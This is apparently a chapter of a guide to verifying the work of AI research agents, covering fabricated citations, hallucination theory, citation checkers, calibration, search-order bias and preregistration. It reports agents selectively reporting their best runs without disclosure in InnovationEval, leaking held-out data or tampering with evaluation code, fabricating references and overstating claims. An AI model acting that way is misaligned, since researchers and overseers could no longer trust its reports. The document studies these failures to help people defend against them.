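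Errors of interpretation are harder to catch automatically. Kosmos found that these fats made up 31.0% of a broader group in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. It presented the difference as a way the brain might protect itself from cold. The evaluator accepted the figures but not the conclusion, partly because untreated mice fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The change might also have been too small to have any effect.

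The 57.9% for interpretations may be too high, since the scientists assumed that the results behind each one were correct. The estimate is also very uncertain, because 11 successes out of 19 are consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues work mostly for Edison or with its collaborators, and they chose the three reports as representative rather than at random.

Kosmos's developers acknowledge that it often makes claims that are too strong and tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. They also say that no automatic method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so an expert needs considerable time to check them all.

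*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. One, about the gene CDO1, was well supported, one was uncertain, and one was false. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate why scientists should test conclusions separately from the numbers. Automatic checks of the simpler numerical claims can free some of their time for this.

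## Preventing fabricated citations and unsupported statements

Numbers from an agent's own experiments should be traceable to its result files, but statements about other people's work depend on published sources. An agent can invent a source, or cite a real one for a claim it doesn't support. Invented sources are easier to count than misused ones, and two research groups published large audits of them in May 2026. Both audits cover the scientific literature as a whole, not just papers written by agents.

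### Invented references in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed entries that were not academic works, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Because some real references always fail such a search due to formatting errors or obscure journals, they measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use.

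By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends continued until December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

That number is inexact. It relies on extrapolation for the last four months of the year, the PubMed Central part comes from a 10% sample, and the main text gives no margin of error. Anything else that made real titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it, although the researchers' sensitivity tests gave similar results. They consider it a lower bound, partly because their matching allowed for differences in spelling and formatting.

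Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked individual references instead. Their letter to *The Lancet*, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, covers papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026. A program compared 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier with the records for those identifiers. It filtered out formatting differences, then searched four databases for the titles that still didn't match. It counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had its title.

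The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate had climbed to one paper in 458 by 2025, and early 2026 (the first seven weeks) was worse still, at one in 277. After three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, the team estimated that 91% of the references it had counted as fabricated really were. It did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed.

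Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. One likely reason for the difference is that Topaz's team skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper often has none. Neither audit shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team also considered paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing as possible causes of the rise.

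In one surgical paper in the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, yet all 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. If a paper has 60 references and one is fake, a reviewer who checks five at random has about an 8% chance of finding it.

Existing review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Specialists in language models miss them too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

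### Why language models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucination to the two main stages of training. The first is *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. If it has never seen the date, or has seen it only once, it can still produce one that looks right.

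The argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Suppose a model has to sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, using the probability it assigns to each. The paper proves that:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies as true or false. |V| ÷ |E| is the ratio of possible true statements to possible false ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the ratio is under 1%, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If δ is close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of statements will produce false statements at least about 20% of the time.

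An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), linked the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

A model can learn which authors and journals are typical of a topic, but it can't use those patterns to work out the exact title, year and page numbers of a paper it has hardly seen, so it may make them up. The results of *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* fit this explanation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fabricated four of 68 citations on major depression, but 31 of 108 on the less familiar topics of binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

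Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", whereas a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points. Developers who tune their models to score well are therefore rewarding guesses. The incentive is real, but the argument is theoretical, and the researchers did not train models under different grading rules to see how much hallucination would fall.

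### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt. The two pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

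With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. The paper lists 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula. The table compares the expected score for answering with and without the penalty.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess is better than leaving the answer blank. With the penalty, the model should decline to answer when it is 70% confident and answer when it is 80% confident.

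A laboratory can set the penalty and the confidence threshold according to the harm an error would do. If one false statement in a review does as much harm as nine correct ones do good, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, so it is safer to use outside checks to catch as many errors as possible first.

### Retrieval and ScientistOne's chain of evidence

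The most effective way to stop an agent inventing references is to keep it from writing them from memory. The laboratory can give the agent a *corpus*, a defined collection of stored papers, and let it cite only those. The agent writes a paper's identifier, and ordinary software fills in the authors, title and DOI (a permanent code for a publication). *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate part of generated references, so filling it in automatically is particularly useful.

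Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a research agent from Google that combines retrieval with checks on its own writing. They require a *chain of evidence*, a recorded path from every claim to its source. The end of the path depends on the type of claim:

| Type of claim | What the chain must lead to |
|---|---|
| Citation | A paper that exists and agrees with the agent's description of it |
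| Number | A recorded output, such as an experiment log |
| Method | The code that carries it out |
| Conclusion | Supporting claims about numbers or methods, through reasoning a reader can check |

ScientistOne starts from two to four papers on a topic and follows their references and citations for up to two steps to collect 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model narrows these to about 500. Other agents read up to 100 of them in full and take notes, and the system records where each paper came from.

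Before drafting, the system writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag naming its evidence, such as a reference or a line in a log. A program confirms that each piece of evidence exists, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system revises the outline and repeats the checks until they find few problems. It then writes the paper and checks every claim again, because rewording can change a claim's meaning. To check a citation, a language model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. The system rewrites or deletes the claims that fail.

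Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research agents on five problems in computer systems. All five agents used the same language model, and each wrote 15 papers.

| System | Where its references came from | References classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | Retrieved papers | 0 of 337 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Retrieved papers | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Retrieved papers and a built-in list | 3 of 196 (1.5%) |
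| AI-Researcher | The model's memory | 21 of 222 (9.5%) |
| DeepScientist | The model's memory | 42 of 201 (20.9%) |

Retrieval is probably the main reason ScientistOne had no hallucinated references, since The AI Scientist also had none and doesn't use ScientistOne's chain of evidence. AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references all came from one entry in a hand-made list supplied with the software. The entry gave a real paper the wrong title, and the software added it to three papers without searching for it.

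The same team built ScientistOne and designed the audit. People confirmed every flag the audit raised, but nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed. Even with a perfect check, finding none among 337 references would be consistent with a true fabrication rate of up to about 0.9%.

Chains of evidence also reduced mismatches between papers and their code, but did not eliminate them. The paper matched the code in 14 of ScientistOne's 15 projects, compared with 3 of 15 for AutoResearchClaw. In the remaining ScientistOne project, the paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that never called a language model.

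A corpus can also lack the paper that an agent needs. Kalai and colleagues point out that training that rewards guessing still favors a guess when a search finds nothing. A narrow corpus may leave out studies that contradict the agent's hypothesis, a form of bias that citation checks can't detect.

### Checking that a reference exists

An agent that can search the open web, or that starts with someone else's reference list, needs a separate check on its citations. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends looking up each DOI or web address in an index such as Crossref or PubMed, and searching for the title. If the cited paper exists, the checker compares its authors, year, journal, volume and pages with those in the reference.

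The second step is necessary because a fake reference may have a working DOI. In the GPT-4o experiment, the model supplied DOIs for 33 of its 35 fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) also describes "Frankenstein" references, which combine details from several real papers.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references that they had already verified by hand. They had found problems in 33 of the references during that manual check, ranging from works they could not trace to incorrect DOIs.

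| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught almost all the faulty references but also flagged half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr list several common causes of problems, including misreading references in PDF files and gaps in the databases. A research agent can avoid the PDF errors by exporting its references as structured data. The test covered only three documents, so the ranking could easily change with a larger sample.

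The best figures for a citation checker with few false alarms come from *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools. The checker, bibtex-updater, caught 82% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the good ones. The same project developed the checker and the benchmark together, and *HALLMARK* advises interpreting the result cautiously.

Even a very good checker will produce many false alarms when most references are real. Suppose an agent's paper has 60 references, three of them false, and a checker catches 95% of false references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. On average, it will catch 2.85 of the three and flag 2.85 of the other 57. The author gets about six flags, and only half are correct. The check is still worthwhile, since a person can look up six references in a few minutes. If the checker catches each false reference independently, it will find all three about 86%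 of the time.

At RefChecker's rates in the hand-verified test, the same paper would get about 32 flags, 29 of them wrong. Fake references are also much rarer in most published papers than in this example. At the arXiv rate of 0.39%, the better checker would correctly flag about four references in every thousand and wrongly flag about 50. A journal should therefore never reject a paper based on a flag alone.

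Asking a language model whether a reference is real works poorly. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models with web search 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% but flagged nearly every reference as invalid, including 88% of the valid ones.

Checking whether a cited work exists may become less reliable as fake references spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear because other papers cite them. A checker should therefore require a publisher's record or the paper itself, not just a search result with the right title.

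### Checking that the source supports the sentence

A reference can pass all of these tests and still not support the sentence it follows. In the photograph project, the agent might write that removing mislabeled photographs always improves accuracy, and cite a real paper in which accuracy improved on only two of five datasets.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured this problem on unsolved biomedical questions. A language-model judge rated 41% of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 real citations as fully supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as not supporting it. For another model, Qwen3.6, the judge rated 20% as not supporting the claim. A second judge gave lower rates of non-supporting citations, 8% for DeepSeek-V4 and 13% for Qwen3.6. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some papers that support the claim in the full text.

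A citation isn't good evidence of where a model got its information. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model cited a passage was separable from whether the statement came from that passage. A builder therefore has to compare each sentence with its cited source after the agent has written it.

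A checking program can retrieve the most relevant passages from the cited paper and use a second model to judge whether they support the sentence citing it. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) first checks the abstract, then searches the full text if the abstract is not enough. This raised micro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 4.5 points compared with strong methods that used only abstracts, though the test set was small.

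*RefVerifier* (2026) gives a better idea of how such a check performs on complete papers, with results from eight real manuscripts and 153 hand-labeled pairs of sentences and references. The tool found all the sentences that needed checking and matched every citation to the right entry in the reference list. However, it chose the correct verdict out of four only 71% of the time. At that rate, about 17 verdicts would be wrong in a paper with 60 citations. The language-model steps took at most 6.3 minutes per paper, so the check is fast enough to run on every draft, but a person should read the source passages cited for important claims.

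Part of the check becomes much more reliable if the agent has to copy the supporting sentence exactly, because a program can then search for it in the stored text of the source. Models often fail this test. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o gave correct exact quotations 41% of the time, and every other model did so no more than 4% of the time. The program can reliably catch an invented quotation, but it can't detect whether the next sentence in the paper contradicts it.

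Checking citations also misses statements that have none. The program should start from a list of every factual claim in the draft, as ScientistOne's does, and flag those without a source. The hardest of these checks to automate is whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. In their audit, Meng and colleagues tested only whether references existed and left a full comparison with the cited text to future work.

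### Checking for retractions

A retracted paper can pass every check described so far, because it exists and its text still supports the sentence. To catch it, the agent has to look up each DOI in a record of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref makes freely available. It should check when it first retrieves a paper and again just before submission, since a journal may retract the paper in between. Badalova and Mayr's comparison of five reference checkers lists no retraction check for any of them, so a laboratory will probably need to add one.

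The main weakness of this check is that journals are slow to act. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged for fabricated references remained uncorrected. A paper that isn't on the list may still have serious faults that somebody has already reported. The check also misses indirect use, for example when an agent cites a review that looks sound but whose main conclusion depends on a retracted trial. A retracted paper can also be a legitimate citation, for example in a history of the controversy around it, so the software should flag the reference for a person to review rather than delete it.

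### Estimating uncertainty

Some statements will still have weak or mixed support, and an estimate of the agent's uncertainty can help decide which ones a person should read. The easiest method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The disagreement alone would have shown that the model was guessing.

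But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. When the researchers asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered two or three in all ten trials, although the correct answer is one.

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence, q, with each answer and add a penalty known as a Brier score to the usual reward for being right:

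reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.04 at 20% confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration, but it doesn't train the model to withhold answers. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which is never below zero, so even a very unlikely answer is no worse than a blank. A laboratory therefore has to apply its own threshold to the stated confidence. A laboratory that uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it this way and should test the confidence figures on questions from its own field. Well-calibrated figures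 can still be bad at separating right answers from wrong ones, as Rabanser and colleagues found with recent agents.

### Letting the agent decline

The final control is to let the agent write "no supporting source found" and treat that as an acceptable result. Asking for this isn't enough. In the birthday example, the prompt told the model to answer only if it knew, and the model still gave a date each time.

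*MuninAI* suggests testing this more directly by withholding the corpus and seeing whether the system still answers. In the photograph project, a colleague could hide the stored papers on mislabeled data and repeat the agent's questions about them. Any detailed answer with a citation would be a warning that the agent was relying on memory.

The laboratory can also test whether the agent follows the abstention rule. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating several thresholds and comparing the results. If the agent answers 200 questions at a threshold of 0.9, about 180 or more of the answers should be right. At 0.5, it should answer more questions and make more mistakes. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave this way.

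An agent that declines every question makes no errors, so the laboratory should always report the share of questions answered alongside the error rate. It also has to decide how to handle the unanswered ones. The bibtex-updater program, for example, can't verify 12–14% of references, or about eight in a list of 60. HALLMARK's scoring counts these as valid when it measures detection, but a laboratory that did the same would let some fabricated references through. Someone should look up those eight by hand before the laboratory submits the paper.

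## Limiting bias in searching, testing and reporting

A report can pass every check on its numbers and citations and still mislead readers. Suppose the agent reports in the photograph project's paper that five published studies found a benefit from removing mislabeled photographs, that its own classifier gained two points, and that the gain was statistically significant. All three statements could be true even if the agent stopped searching before it reached four studies that found no benefit, reported only the best of thirty-one classifiers, and kept trying statistical tests until the sixth gave a significant result.

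Human authors leave things out too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored how much these papers disclose about their methods and found many gaps but no false statements. It recommends that testing software write the disclosures automatically, because reviewers can't easily spot missing information. Twelve papers are a small sample, but the advice suits research agents well because their work already runs through software.

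### How the order of search results changes the evidence

An agent that finds a supporting paper early may look for similar papers and stop before it finds any that disagree. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving agents a fixed pool of documents for each question. Each document had a score from −1 to +1 for the side it supported, and the pool's average score served as the reference. The study then changed only the order of the search results, putting supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in another.

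One test ran Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset with evidence for and against each claim. The researchers replaced the agent's search tool but left its planning and writing unchanged. Both runs in a pair began with the same query. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs, and the sequence of documents read differed in 75%.

After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two reading orders, on a scale 2 units wide. In 49% of runs, those two documents had a different overall stance (for, against or neutral) from the full pool.

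Two documents is a very short search, and the researchers chose how strongly the ranking favored one side. On 200 medical questions, the difference after four documents was smaller (0.24). But longer searches don't necessarily solve the problem. In a separate PERSPECTRUM test with up to ten rounds, the order shifted the average by 0.96, although the program that picked the documents took the assigned order into account.

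Another experiment tested the agent's choice of documents separately from its decision to stop searching. Either the agent or a random draw chose each document, and the search ended either when the agent decided or after ten rounds. Across 4,800 searches, the effect of the agent's choices on a given question was fairly repeatable (0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the effect of its stopping decisions was not (0.10). Rerunning the same agent may therefore repeat a one-sided choice of papers instead of averaging it out.

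### Correcting for a one-sided search

Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction, called CESS, that gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose. Suppose a pool has five documents that support a claim, scored +1, and five that oppose it, scored -1, so the average score is 0. In each round, the agent has a 16% chance of picking each supporting document but only a 4% chance of picking each opposing one. After five picks, it has four supporting documents and one opposing one, with an average score of 0.6.

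The correction divides each score by the size of the pool times the document's chance of selection. A supporting document then counts as 1 ÷ (10 × 0.16), or 0.625, and an opposing one as −1 ÷ (10 × 0.04), or −2.5. The four supporting documents add up to 2.5, which cancels the opposing one, so the corrected average is 0.

If the agent had picked three supporting documents and two opposing ones, however, the corrected average would be −0.63. To reduce such swings, CESS predicts every document's score before the search and keeps only part of the correction:

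estimate = m̄ + λ × (1 ÷ K) × Σ (Y − m) ÷ (N × p × s)

Here m̄ is the average predicted score of the N documents in the pool. For each document the agent reads, Y is the actual score, m is the predicted score, p is the chance of picking it, and s is the chance that the search lasted until that round. K is the maximum number of rounds, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to keep. The example above uses predictions of 0, a fixed number of rounds (s = 1) and the full correction (λ = 1). CESS also keeps its estimates between −1 and +1.

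In the test with the public agent, CESS cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23, but most of this gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own. In the ten-round test, CESS had a larger error (0.31) than a simpler method that pulled the agent's average toward a typical value from other questions (0.24). When Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simple alternative at equal accuracy, CESS was detectably less sensitive to the order of results in 10 of 28 comparisons and never more sensitive.

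A laboratory whose agent searches the open web usually can't apply the correction, because the laboratory doesn't know the full pool of documents or the chance of picking each one. It can still run a similar experiment by reversing or shuffling the search results, rerunning the agent, and checking whether the conclusion changes. The comparison should use the uncorrected evidence from each run, since CESS is designed to make both runs estimate the same average, which would hide the effect of the order.

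### The choices open to an agent

Once the search is over, an agent that can run hundreds of analyses has many chances to find a favorable result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that can change a study's outcome. The paper is about experiments with AI agents as participants, but most of the choices also arise when an agent is the researcher. The last column of the table below applies them to the photograph project.

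| Group | Choices on Vaccaro's list | How the photograph project could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, settings, computing budget, extra training | The agent trains its favored classifier for longer than the rival |
| Tools and environment | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number of agents, timing of requests | It changes the image-loading software after a poor score |
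| Prompts | Wording, examples, length, retrieved documents, order | It rewords the request for mislabeled photographs until the accuracy rises |
| Design | Tasks, test items, sample size | It keeps the dataset with the largest gain |
| Handling of responses | Interpretation, refusals, validity rules, retries | It repeats crashed runs for only one method |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of comparisons, exclusions | It drops a run after seeing the score |
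| Reporting | Selective results, hypotheses written afterward, hidden pilot studies | It presents a chance pattern as its original hypothesis |

Four datasets, two accuracy measures, three rules for excluding runs and five statistical tests already allow 120 different analyses, each of which might look reasonable in a paper.

Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with *anchoring*, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull an estimate toward it. She tested nine language models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers, 2,430 combinations in all. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the anchoring index she used. Her results ranged from below zero, meaning that the number pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have picked combinations that supported almost any conclusion. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between models and questions,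 and Vaccaro presents the test only as an illustration.

Chance alone produces false discoveries when an agent runs many tests. Suppose an agent tests 20 effects, none of them real, and accepts any result significant at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Tests on the same data are usually correlated, which tends to lower this figure, but it can remain far above 5%.

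A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive just under 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect, and readers can't apply it correctly to a paper that mentions only one of the 20 tests.

### InnovationEval and the best of many runs

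Picking the highest score causes a similar problem even when nobody runs a statistical test. In InnovationEval, which Owen (2026) of the research organization Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Once the evaluation removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

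The submitted scores came from real runs, so they could have passed a check for invented numbers. The improvement was misleading because the reader didn't know how many attempts each score had taken.

Nearly identical runs can produce an apparent gain because training depends partly on chance. Suppose ten runs are equally good and their scores vary only through normally distributed noise. All ten fall below a given score x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability for one run. If φ(x) is the corresponding density and x is in standard deviations from the mean, the average value of the best score is:

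∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

On average, the best of ten equal runs is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the figure for other numbers of runs, with an example that uses a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

| Equal runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean, in standard deviations | Apparent gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
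| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 31 | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the inflation worse. If the agent tests ten equally good runs on five datasets and submits the run with the best overall average, that average will be about 0.69 standard deviations too high (1.54 ÷ √5), provided the noise is independent. If it submits the best score for each dataset, the average will be 1.54 standard deviations too high, and no single run may have achieved it. These figures are illustrative, not estimates from InnovationEval.

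Readers also need to know how often an agent fails. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on five research tasks from published papers, and it improved on the supplied baselines in only one of 15 evaluations. A paper reporting only that success could be accurate and still mislead readers about how often the agent succeeds.

Even with a complete set of results, the score depends on the rule for counting them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) recalculated scores on MLE-Bench, which tests agents on data-science competitions, without changing the submissions. The pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass but 13.3% when only gold medals counted. In another comparison, the gap between two scores was 15.6 percentage points when missing submissions counted as failures and 13.3 when they were left out. The nine crashed runs in the photograph project could likewise be counted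 as failures or left out.

### Committing to a plan

*Preregistration* means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It limits the choices a researcher can make after seeing the results. Vaccaro adapts it to experiments with AI agents by requiring the plan to state the exact model version, settings and prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, and the grounds for excluding responses. If the study will test several models or prompts, the plan must list them all, and the paper must report them all.

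The template allows some changes. For example, researchers can state in the plan that they will give the agent 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot test is below 20%. They can also explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory and don't present them as tests of a hypothesis they had from the beginning.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, since a researcher can keep trying until something works. Publishing the code isn't a substitute, because the final code doesn't show the versions the researcher abandoned.

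A more serious objection is that someone could run the whole search first and then register the winning analysis. In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. People can lie about both, but when a research agent does the work, a laboratory can compare the disclosure with the job scheduler's records.

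Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting. But researchers who preregister may also choose different questions, so this doesn't prove that preregistration caused the difference. Vaccaro has not tested whether her template reduces false findings.

### Withholding test data and fixing the selection rule

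Preregistration is much easier to enforce if the agent can't see the data that will decide the question. The laboratory can keep the final test photographs on a separate computer, accept one finished classifier, and return one score. File permissions should enforce these limits, because a study cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that agents sometimes leak held-out data or tamper with the evaluation code when they can.

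The number of test scores the agent receives matters as much as its access to the test files, because it can select on the test data using the scores alone. On a test set of 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the agent submits ten equally good classifiers and keeps the best, the reported accuracy could be about 2.2 points too high, assuming the classifiers' errors are independent.

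A complete log of attempts lets a reader count the submissions, including the failed ones. But a log of 400 runs doesn't show which result the agent should have reported, so the plan also needs a selection rule. For example, the agent could choose the setting with the best average validation score over five runs, then report that setting's average over five new runs. The new average excludes the lucky scores that helped the setting win. The competing method needs the same number of attempts, or the comparison will favor the method with more.

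The AI company Prime Intellect used a rule of this kind when it asked agents to train a language model in as few steps as possible. A new record counted only if the mean loss (a measure of prediction error) was below 3.28 and the result met the rulebook's significance threshold. Using the mean makes it harder to set a record with one lucky run, but an agent that keeps trying can still pass by chance. If each useless change had a 1% chance of passing, an agent that tried 100 would have a 63% chance of setting at least one false record. Someone should therefore repeat the winning run with new random seeds before announcing the record.

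### The Evidence-based Agent Stack

Medical researchers have long dealt with selective evidence through *systematic reviews*, which follow a written protocol for finding, choosing and judging studies. Luechtefeld and Hartung (2026), in *Evidence-based AI*, propose having agents follow the same procedure. Their Evidence-based Agent Stack divides a review among agents with narrow jobs, each of which has to leave a record that a person can inspect:

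| Job | Record |
|---|---|
| Frame the question | Protocol |
| Search for studies | Search log |
| Screen them | Chart of how many studies the agent kept and excluded |
| Extract the data | Table of findings |
| Judge the risk of bias | Table of judgments |
| Combine the results | Statistical or other synthesis |
| Connect causes and mechanisms | Causal graph |
| Assess uncertainty | List of uncertainties |
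| Move from evidence to a decision | Table of trade-offs and recommendations |

An agent can start its job only when the earlier records meet set criteria. For example, the protocol must be locked before screening begins, so an agent can't change the inclusion rules to remove an inconvenient study. If a paper omits a value, the extraction agent has to write "not reported" instead of guessing, and every number must have a link to a passage in its source.

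In a *risk-of-bias appraisal*, a reviewer judges whether a study's design could have distorted its result. For a clinical trial, the reviewer might check whether patients were assigned to treatments at random and whether many dropped out. In the stack, an agent can draft these judgments and collect the evidence for them, but people make the final decisions. Appraisal helps address a weakness of simply counting papers, which gives a small, badly designed study the same weight as a large, careful one.

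The stack is a proposal and has not been tested. Luechtefeld and Hartung point to related tools, including MALADE, a set of agents that finds harmful drug effects and performed well against a reference table. That result doesn't show that the full stack produces less biased reviews. Luechtefeld and Hartung acknowledge that published tests of agents for evidence synthesis are limited.

The protocol should also require a search for contrary evidence, with its own queries and a minimum number of papers to read. For the photograph project, this could mean searching for conditions under which removing mislabeled data lowers accuracy. A separate agent that hasn't seen the first agent's conclusion could run the queries. But the report shouldn't give one weak study the same weight as ten strong ones just to appear balanced.

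An agent may not act on the contrary evidence it finds. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that in Kirgis and colleagues' two projects, the review tools raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents continued in unpromising directions. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. The laboratory should require a written answer to each serious objection and have a person decide whether each answer is good enough.

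### Agreement with the user's hypothesis

A scientist can introduce bias before the agent does anything. If she asks it to show that removing mislabeled photographs improves accuracy, she has told it which answer she wants. Language models may adapt their answers to a user's stated views, a tendency called *sycophancy*. This could affect the first search query, the choice of tests and the wording of the conclusion.

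The anchoring experiment tested whether a number in the prompt changed the model's estimate. The effect varied so much between combinations that a laboratory can't assume its agent will resist a suggestion. Agents may also hold on to a favored explanation without any pressure from a user. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Eulig argues that research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict.

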